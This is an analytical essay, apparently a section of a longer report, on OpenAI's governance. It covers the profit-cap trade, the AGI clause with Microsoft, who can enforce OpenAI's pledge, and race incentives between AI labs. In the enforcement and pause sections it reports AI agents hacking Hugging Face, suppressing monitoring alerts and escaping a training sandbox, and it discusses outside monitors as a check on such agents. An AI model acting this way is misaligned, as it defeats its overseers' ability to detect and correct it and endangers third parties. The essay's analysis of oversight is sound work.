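Investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after those five days, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that, according to The Conversation (2026), would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company without caps on profits. OpenAI would therefore owe money if it kept its old structure, whereas Schelling's house buyer made his promise believable by arranging to lose money if he broke it.

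On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan that promised "a stronger non-profit supported by the for-profit's success" (OpenAI, 2024). According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the plan in practice meant an ordinary public benefit corporation and an entirely separate nonprofit, which would run charitable programmes with no explicit connection to AI safety. Fortune (2024) noted that the limits on investors' returns were likely to be removed too.

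In May 2025, after the discussions with the two attorneys general, OpenAI gave up the part of the plan that would have ended the charity's control. If investors had been unable to accept a charity in charge, they should have left then, but they didn't. Altman said SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). He also said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

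This is the defenders' best evidence. It suggests that investors had been bargaining over control and would accept less of it when regulators stood in the way. But they did not give way on profits. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank's approval of a further $22.5 billion in October 2025 depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring. The restructuring replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. Microsoft's $92 billion target would have reached about $132 billion after two increases of 20%. Instead, Microsoft received shares worth about $135 billion, with no cap on their returns.

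### What the charity gave up with the cap

The charity gave up its claim on everything above the caps in exchange for 26% of the company and the warrant. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

Call the company's value *V* and the total that all the investors could receive *C*. Once *V* is larger than *C*, the charity would receive *V − C* under the cap, against 0.26 × *V* with its present stake. The cap is better for the charity when

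*V − C > 0.26V*, or *V > C ÷ 0.74*

Trial testimony provides an estimate of *C*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone up to their limits. That total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, which leaves about $269 billion for the investors. Dividing by 0.74 gives $363 billion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed.

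| Value of the company | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | At most $6 billion | $52 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $981 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,731 billion | $1,300 billion |

On these figures, the charity gave up about $101 billion at the October 2025 valuation, and would give up more than $3 trillion if AGI made the company worth $5 trillion. But this simple calculation treats the company's value as cash that OpenAI pays out all at once, and it ignores the warrant, any dilution of the 26%, and everyone who invested after the 2023 agreement. Under the old system, each of those later investors would have had their own cap, which would have raised *C*.

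The yearly increases matter more. If every investor's limit rose by 20% each year, the break-even value would be $436 billion after one increase and $523 billion after two, slightly more than OpenAI was worth in October 2025. After ten increases it would be about $2.25 trillion. So by 2025 the cap was worth much less to the charity than the 2019 announcement suggests, and much of that loss had already happened when OpenAI agreed to the increases.

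The most doubtful assumption is that the company would have been worth the same under either arrangement. OpenAI argues that investors would not have paid for the computing power if their profits had stayed capped. With *C* at $269 billion, the charity would still have matched its actual $130 billion stake if the company had been worth $399 billion, about a fifth less than it was. After two increases in the limits, the company would have had to be worth $517 billion. So the charity could have kept the cap, lost some investment and been no worse off only if the limits had stayed near their 2023 level.

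The two claims also carry different risks. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI ends up worth $200 billion and a 10% chance that it ends up worth $5 trillion. If the cap never increased, the capped arrangement would give the charity about $477 billion on average, against $177 billion for the 26% stake. But in the 90% case, the capped arrangement would give it $6 billion or less. A charity that wants to fund medical research next year has good reason to prefer the shares. The pledge, however, concerns the unlikely case in which one company builds AGI and becomes extremely rich, and in that case the public's claim fell from nearly everything to about a quarter.

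Schizer also complained that the nonprofit's own allocation was only about 2.2% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large. Taken alone, this comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because the nonprofit's main claim was to whatever remained after the caps. Schizer's more serious point was that the yearly increases would reduce that remainder. OpenAI called three experts to rebut him, according to Local News Matters.

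### The clause about AGI

As another protection, the agreement with Microsoft licensed only technology that fell short of AGI, so if OpenAI built AGI, its largest investor would have no right to it. OpenAI said that its nonprofit board would decide when it had built AGI.

The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a contract worth billions, and the companies adopted a financial one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A system could outperform people at most work and still not count as AGI if it couldn't earn enough. Microsoft would lose its access only when the technology could earn enough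 to pay the early investors in full.

Musk's lawyer told the jury that the 2023 agreement already gave Microsoft rights to AGI, but OpenAI (2025) presented rights to models built after AGI as new. The financial definition of AGI may explain the difference, because it could have let Microsoft keep using a system that most people would call AGI.

| | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What that decision changes for Microsoft |
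|---|---|---|
| Original terms | OpenAI's nonprofit board | It has no licence to the AGI |
| 2023 terms, as reported | A test based on about $100 billion in profits | It has no licence to systems that pass the test |
| October 2025 terms | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify the claim | It loses exclusivity, its share of revenue and its rights to research methods, but keeps models and products through 2032 |
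| April 2026 terms | Nobody, for the licence and revenue terms announced | Nothing: it has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and a capped share of revenue through 2030 |

The 2025 terms already limited what depended on the panel. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, for example, would end in 2030 even if the panel had verified nothing by then. The companies went further in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 however far the technology advances.

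The pledge lost its clearest contractual barrier between AGI and a large investor, but that barrier was never very strong. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration, and a court might have spent years deciding what counted as AGI. Calendar dates are much easier to enforce. The licence is also no longer exclusive, so OpenAI may license its models to others, though the announcement doesn't oblige it to.

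### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 and asked for independence afterwards. The London laboratory's founders obtained an agreement on ethics and safety as part of the sale. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that this agreement would put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an ethics board, whose members the companies had not named.

The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2021, one idea was a structure used by nonprofit groups, because the founders thought that no single corporation should control such powerful AI, which is almost the wording of the pledge. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

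DeepMind had very little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. DeepMind also had no charity among its owners, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect. At OpenAI the charity existed before the investors did, and they could not remove it without attracting the regulators' attention. Whether a company adopts its mission structure before or after it takes investors' money may therefore matter more than how noble the mission sounds.

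Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form much like the PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended that status by 9 May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Later in May 2024, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion.

The timing of xAI's decision to drop its public benefit corporation (PBC) status looks suspicious, but no public evidence shows that the investors asked for it. They had little reason to, since Anthropic has raised far more as a PBC. The better explanation may be that the status was easy to drop, because no charity or independent trust had to consent and the public learned of the change more than a year later. The case is weak evidence about the pressure of capital, but it shows that a mission is weak when the owners can delete it by themselves. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, now owns xAI.

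### What would settle the question

Four companies are too few to estimate how often mission structures fail, and they are not independent cases. Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. OpenAI's repeated changes aren't separate tests either, since each made the next easier. The sample also leaves out any laboratory that refused investors' terms and ran out of money before the public heard of it.

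A few cases are enough to show that a mission structure can raise money on this scale. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026 with the Foundation still appointing its directors, and Anthropic's listing shows that investors will pay record sums for shares that give them almost no control. But founders' describing a structure as a commitment does not guarantee that it will hold. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission, and the cap was gone less than seven years later.

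OpenAI's investors gained most on profits, where they won higher limits on their returns and then no limits. The charity's formal right to control the company survived every round, though once only because regulators stepped in. So the critics are right about who gets the profits, and the defenders have so far been right about formal control. The main reason to doubt that formal control is enough is November 2023, when the charity's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days.

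Several documents could narrow the dispute. The contracts from the 2024 funding round would show whether investors insisted on ending the charity's control or only on ending the caps. Any valuation the nonprofit's directors relied on when they accepted 26% would show what they thought the old claim was worth and whether they allowed for the yearly increases. If the directors had reliable evidence that investors would otherwise have withdrawn, the exchange would look much better than it does in the table.

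The structure's next test may come soon. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and in December it was seeking private money at a lower valuation than it had first wanted. Almost all the evidence so far comes from years when investors were competing to get in, and a company that is short of cash has to accept harder terms. The defenders would have evidence they now lack if the Foundation's Class N shares and its safety committee's powers came through such a round unchanged, or if the Foundation turned down money offered on condition that they be weakened. If OpenAI weakened either one to close a deal, the critics' account would fit what happened to control as well as it already fits what happened to profits.

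## Who can enforce the pledge once it is broken

If OpenAI weakened the Foundation's powers in order to close a deal, somebody would have to take it to court. OpenAI's defenders can point out that two attorneys general made it change its plans in 2025 and can act again. Critics reply that the public, which the charity exists to benefit, has no right to sue, and that the people who can sue lack either the evidence or the will.

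An enforcer needs information and money as well as a legal right to act, and that right varies a good deal.

| Who might act | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, under charity law | The charity's directors misused its assets or neglected its purpose | Repayment to the charity, a ban on a transaction, removal of directors |
| Attorney general, under consumer or nuisance law | The company deceived people or endangered the public | Penalties, surrender of gains, safer practices |
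| Donor | The gift carried a binding purpose, the charity broke it, and the donor sued in time | Repayment to the charity, reversal of a restructuring |
| Director of the charity | Fellow directors broke their duties | Much the same as for an attorney general under charity law |
| Shareholders of a PBC | No sensible director would have struck that balance | An order stopping or changing a decision, rarely damages |
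| Employee | The company punished them for raising a concern | Compensation or reinstatement for that employee |
| Member of the public | The company injured them personally | Compensation for the injury |

The rows about charities matter only for OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI.

### What the attorneys general have done

Since the October 2025 agreement, both attorneys general have concentrated on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena. Two weeks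 later Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company, just under four months after OpenAI had disclosed the attack, which is fast for a case of this size.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

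The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not charity law or the October 2025 agreement. Attorney General Bonta can therefore win without proving anything about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so a victory would not show that anyone can enforce that purpose.

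Consumer law probably can't enforce the pledge either. OpenAI made fairly specific statements about monitoring its models and testing them in isolated environments, and a judge can compare those statements with what happened in July. A judge would have much less to check in "This transformation should belong to everyone", which OpenAI's lawyers would call an aspiration.

The penalties look small beside the possible gains. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000. Courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation, which is how California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing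 of pelvic mesh. That is still only 0.6% of the $50 billion gain in the earlier example.

A heavy penalty would also fall partly on the public. The Foundation is a defendant and might have to pay out of charitable money. Every $1 billion the company paid would also reduce the value of the Foundation's 26% stake by about $260 million. Bonta is also asking for court orders, which don't have this drawback, including orders for better monitoring and secure test environments. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices, though it would be hard to calculate what OpenAI earned by testing a model it had not released.

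Bonta has enough lawyers, with eight listed under his name in the complaint, but he says he lacks information. The October 2025 agreement gives him regular meetings with OpenAI's senior staff, yet he alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively, and no court has yet decided who is right. But if an official with subpoena powers and a signed agreement can't get a full list of incidents, a private litigant would probably do worse.

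Fifteen state attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests behind the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. These actions all concern safety or consumer protection. The action closest to OpenAI's governance is a letter, noted in the *OpenAI Report Card*, in which ten attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before a listing.

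Voters elect the attorneys general of both California and Delaware, so campaign money can influence who holds those offices. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the attorney general's race before Delaware's Democratic primary. This does not show that OpenAI paid for any of the advertising. But Delaware has only about a million people, so a modest budget can have a large effect there.

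### Musk's lawsuit

Donors normally give up control of a gift, so to sue, they generally have to show that the money came with a binding purpose. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million, claimed that his gift had one. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping with the breach.

Musk wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the restructuring undone, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the sum at $150 billion, to go to a charitable trust.

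Press accounts disagree about when Musk sued because he did it twice. Gold and Delouya give February 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) gives March 2024 and adds that he refiled in federal court a few months later. Both dates refer to the first suit, which Musk filed in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and withdrew that June. He filed the case that went to trial, federal case 4:24-cv-04722 (OpenAI, 2026), on 5 August 2024.

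The filing date decided the case. Musk had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two to sue over unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Counting back from August 2024, when he filed his second suit, gives cut-offs of August 2021 and August 2022, which match those reported in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021, because Musk added Microsoft to the case in November 2024. Dropping his first suit and filing again seems to have moved the cut-offs for the main claims about five months later.

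On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the finding at once and dismissed the claims.

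The court did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke one, or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. The experts disagreed on the merits. Schizer testified for Musk, while Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard said they saw no problem with the for-profit company, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. After the verdict, Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had without question stolen a charity, and OpenAI's lawyer said the company would remain faithful to its mission, but the verdict supports neither claim.

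Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) explains that the court would review the judge's decision and give the jury's verdict no independent weight. Even if Musk won, the appeal would probably lead to more proceedings on the merits, not a finding that OpenAI broke its promise. The Ninth Circuit appeal that International Business Times reported over the summer is in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

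The verdict also did not cover Musk's antitrust claims, which the judge had separated from the charity claims for a later phase. One alleges that OpenAI pressed investors not to fund its rivals. Proving this would show harm to competition, which matters to the pledge, but would not show that a charity neglected its purpose.

Legal time limits are poorly suited to this kind of promise. A donor who sues at the first sign of change has little evidence, but waiting for more may mean missing the deadline. OpenAI changed in steps over seven years, and there was no single year when it was obviously time to sue. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charity case, so he could still act on much of what Musk could not, but he has agreed not to object to the restructuring itself.

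Musk was also a poor stand-in for the public, since he owned a competitor and had once sought control of OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) countersued him. Attorney General Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit because it did not see how the suit served California's public interest (Mathew, 2025). Still, Musk obtained hundreds of pages of emails, messages and diaries that no member of the public could have demanded.

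### Directors, shareholders and employees

The Foundation's directors have the best access of anyone. A Delaware director may inspect the corporation's books for any purpose reasonably related to the job. California law lets a single director of a charity sue over a breach of charitable trust, though OpenAI would probably argue that Delaware law governs a Delaware charity. If the California rule applied, Kolter or Christiano could go to court without first winning over five colleagues. But a director who sues the rest of the board can expect to lose their cooperation, and probably the seat, and would find it far easier to resign.

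Shareholders in a PBC can pool their holdings to reach Delaware's threshold for suing over how directors balance interests. At a listed company they need $2 million of stock, which is about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price of $97.17, so 2,000 people with $1,000 of stock each could sue together. At OpenAI, which is still unlisted, they would need 2% of the shares. The Foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than that, but the Foundation can replace the directors instead of suing, and Microsoft has little reason to sue to have AGI shared more widely.

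Winning a suit is harder than reaching the threshold to bring one. Under Delaware law, directors meet their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. If Anthropic's directors kept AGI for the company's own use for a year, and their minutes recorded that they had weighed public access against safety, shareholders who sued would almost certainly lose. If they won, they might get an order changing the decision, but probably not damages.

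Employees usually learn of a breach before anyone else. California's SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers. Bonta's complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Employees can't sue to enforce the mission, so their main power is to inform someone who can, or to leave. Many also own shares, which might lose value if a case succeeded.

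### The public

Members of the public can ask an attorney general to act. The campaign group Public Citizen did so by letter twice in early 2024, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. In October 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been investigating OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, so the investigation began at about the time of the letters. They may have helped prompt it, but so may Musk's first lawsuit, which he filed in the same weeks.

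A group that petitions has no right to an answer and no say in a settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta won. That commitment benefits California but does nothing for a farmer in Bihar. California and Delaware together have about 0.5% of the world's people, and nobody else can vote for either state's attorney general.

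### Proposals for stronger enforcement

The *OpenAI Report Card* told Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Not For Private Gain and other critics have proposed fully separate boards, outside consent to amendments, rights for third parties to sue, and monitors with their own funding.

Separate boards would give the Foundation directors who owe the company nothing. Nine new directors at $300,000 a year and a staff of 20 at $500,000 each would cost about $13 million a year, less than a third of what the Foundation gave away in 2025. The change would cause some delay, because directors who do not sit on the company's board would need briefing before they could judge a model or a contract. OpenAI's worry about "fragmented governance" is reasonable for this reason, and the staff would be the best way to address it. Competitors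 would find this reform hard to misuse, as long as nobody with a stake in a competitor could serve on the Foundation's board.

Requiring outside consent would turn California's right to 21 days' notice into a veto. OpenAI could not change its mission, the Class N shares or the safety committee's powers unless an attorney general or a court agreed. This would take few resources and fix the agreement's plainest weakness, but it could delay a legitimate change, and a funding round that depended on it, for months. Treating no reply by a deadline as consent would shorten the delay, but bad changes could then pass when the office was busy. An official with a veto could also demand favours in return for approval, as the headquarters promise suggests. Competitors could lobby that official, whereas a court would be harder to lobby but slower to decide.

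Letting third parties sue would help most if both attorneys general lost interest, but lawsuits can be slow, and this right is the easiest to abuse. Musk's federal case took 21 months to reach a verdict, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of how long the best open models take to catch up with closed ones. A rule that let anyone sue would invite every competitor to demand OpenAI's internal documents. California partly solves this by letting its attorney general authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue over a charity in the state's name. That screens out competitors, but it leaves the decision with the official whose inaction is the problem. A better rule might give a few named nonprofits the right to sue, bar anyone with a commercial interest, and send any money recovered to the charity. The time limit for suing could run from the day OpenAI disclosed a change, so that the deadline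 was clear.

A funded monitor would address the shortage of information by working inside the company, seeing its incident records and test results, and reporting to the attorneys general. Fifty staff at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, roughly the amount by which OpenAI's spending exceeds its income every five hours. The staff would need to be good engineers. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. Bonta says OpenAI's own agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts, and someone who read only the alerts would have missed this.

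A monitor need not delay anything, because it would watch and report rather than approve decisions. The main danger is that it leaks information to competitors, and barring it from working for them for a few years would reduce that risk. It might also grow too friendly with OpenAI, which would fund it, so the attorneys general should choose the monitor and OpenAI should pay through a fixed levy. Of the four reforms, this one seems the most useful for its cost. A monitor could not stop a breach, but with one in place, Bonta would not have needed a subpoena to learn how many incidents had occurred.

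### What would settle the dispute

California's suit will provide some evidence about whether a determined attorney general can eventually get the facts. If a judge makes OpenAI hand over its full incident records within a few months, that will support the defenders, who can argue that the answer is yes. If the case takes years, or ends in a settlement that keeps the records sealed, the critics will have the stronger argument.

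Neither outcome would show that anyone can enforce the mission itself. That would require an attorney general to sue under charity law or the October 2025 agreement over a decision about control or benefit, such as a plan to give up the Class N shares. The attorney general would then have to win an order that OpenAI obeyed. A court could also settle part of the question against the critics by ruling that OpenAI's founding statements never bound it. Musk's case might have produced a ruling either way if he had sued in time.

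## Whether a company will give up its lead when its pledge asks it to

OpenAI's most demanding founding promise is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. A court would struggle to enforce this promise even if it wanted to. A company that doesn't want any single firm to own AGI may have to slow down or help a rival just when being first is most valuable. Optimists point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage. Sceptics reply that each company chose its own delay, decided when to end it, and kept competing.

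### The stop-and-assist clause

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise that follows leaves OpenAI a great deal of discretion.

OpenAI's pledge requires the rival to be a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI did not say whose values count or who would decide whether a rival qualifies, so in practice it would be assessing its own competitor. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it and it presents itself as the careful company. But OpenAI could answer that a firm controlled by seven founders doesn't share its values, and nobody could prove that answer wrong.

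The rival must also come close to building AGI "before we do". The Charter offers "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" only as what a typical trigger "might be". Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 70% chance of reaching AGI within two years and itself an 80% chance. The rival passes the numerical test, but OpenAI can say that it expects to get there first and so has no obligation. Altman's forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of 2026 could support that claim. The clause applies only to a developer that has fallen behind, so it never requires a company to give up a real lead, and a company confident enough of finishing first never has to stop.

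To "stop competing" could mean ending all frontier training, withdrawing products, or only ceasing to compete with one rival while still competing with Google. To "start assisting" could mean sending money, researchers, chips or model weights. OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to accept OpenAI's terms. Assistance has also become harder to give because OpenAI now has many outside shareholders, whereas it had none in 2018. Handing over chips or models might also count as selling material assets, which requires the Foundation's written approval.

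The clause was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August 2026, four months after Altman published principles that allow the company to revise its positions. According to Not For Private Gain, the clause isn't legally binding, so it is probably only a published statement.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help the leader also fits badly with the rest of its pledge. Keeping it would leave one fewer developer and make the leader stronger, which could help produce the "sole winner" that OpenAI now says it doesn't want.

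### Why both companies may race

Suppose two companies can each hold back or race, and that AGI is worth $100 billion in total.

- If both hold back, they split the $100 billion, with a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves them nothing.
- If both race, they still split it, but the chance of disaster is 40%.
- If only one races, it takes $80 billion and the other $20 billion, with a 30% chance of disaster.

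The figures are illustrative. Multiplying each prize by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the average result in billions of dollars, with company A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| A races | 56, 14 | 30, 30 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (56 against 45) or races (30 against 14). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 30, although each would get 45 if both held back.

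In the game so far, the companies lose only the prize if there is a disaster. The game changes if each company also counts a disaster as a further loss of *D* billion dollars.

| Further loss from a disaster (*D*) | If the other holds back | If the other races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $55 billion | Race | Race | Both race |
| $55 billion to $160 billion | Hold back | Race | Depends on trust |
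| Above $160 billion | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with much the same three outcomes. The model also has a fourth, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is restricted.

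A penalty can also change the result. If a disaster causes no further loss, a company gains $11 billion by racing against a rival that holds back, so an expected penalty of $11 billion cancels that gain. The expected penalty has to reach $16 billion to make the company hold back even when its rival races. If the chance of enforcement is 20%, the fines would have to be $55 billion and $80 billion, respectively.

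Verification can deter cheating without a fine. Suppose each company holds back but will start racing as soon as it catches the other racing. A company caught cheating before it finishes its model ends up with 30, while one caught later or never gets 56. Honest restraint brings 45, so cheating has no advantage once the chance of early detection reaches 11 ÷ 26, or about 42%.

It is difficult for outsiders to detect early that a company is using its AI to train a successor, because the data centre looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

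Fear of disaster may do less than the second table suggests if a company thinks somebody will build AGI anyway. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds on an earlier model in which a disaster hurts the second company as much as the first. Suppose AGI would earn $300 billion if it were safe and costs the first company $100 billion to build. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, and a disaster would cost each company $500 billion. If the first company takes three-quarters of the earnings, its average result is

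*0.8 × 0.75 × 300 − 0.2 × 500 − 100 = −$20 billion*

The second company pays no building cost in this model, but it averages *0.8 × 0.25 × 300 − 0.2 × 500*, or −$40 billion. Both companies would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each would rather be first than second. Kapelko calls this range of values the "Suicide Region". In this example, sharing the gains more evenly takes the companies out of that region. With a 60–40 split, the first company averages −$56 billion and the second −$4 billion, so neither wants to hurry.

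A company may also race because it trusts itself more than its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds AGI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. For that developer, stopping alone would make the world more dangerous. The reasoning is sincere and hard to fault given those estimates, but every company can reason the same way about itself.

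### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change makes sense in the game, where a company that keeps an unconditional promise while its rival races gets 14, the worst result in the table. The new promise is more believable because the company gives up less by keeping it, but it covers fewer situations.

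OpenAI's clause applies when OpenAI is behind, and Anthropic's revised promise applies when Anthropic is well ahead. Neither covers a close race, but Amodei says, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

OpenAI's pauses came after its own systems misbehaved. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) links the September pause to an AI agent that escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

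The pauses probably did hurt OpenAI. But a company whose agents are escaping has its own reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the risk of a worse incident. An airline likewise has reason to ground its planes after a crash, even though it intends to fly the same routes again. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will repair a dangerous system, but weak evidence that it would let a rival reach AGI first.

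In September, after the two pauses and before the autumn's listings, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He proposed evaluators working inside every frontier company, joint limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI followed.

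By mid-October six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it knows itself.

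As Gyges (2026) objected in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. This would be a serious flaw if METR had to stop Anthropic, but in the game an evaluator only has to notice racing early and tell the other players, and expelling the evaluator would also warn them. The arrangement still needs comparable evaluators at every leading company. Mowshowitz complains in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

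In its prospectus, Anthropic was less enthusiastic about slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads it in thezvi, Anthropic will host evaluators but thinks other steps to slow development have to be taken across the industry. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop by using AI to build better AI. This is close to saying in writing that a company gets the worst outcome if it alone holds back.

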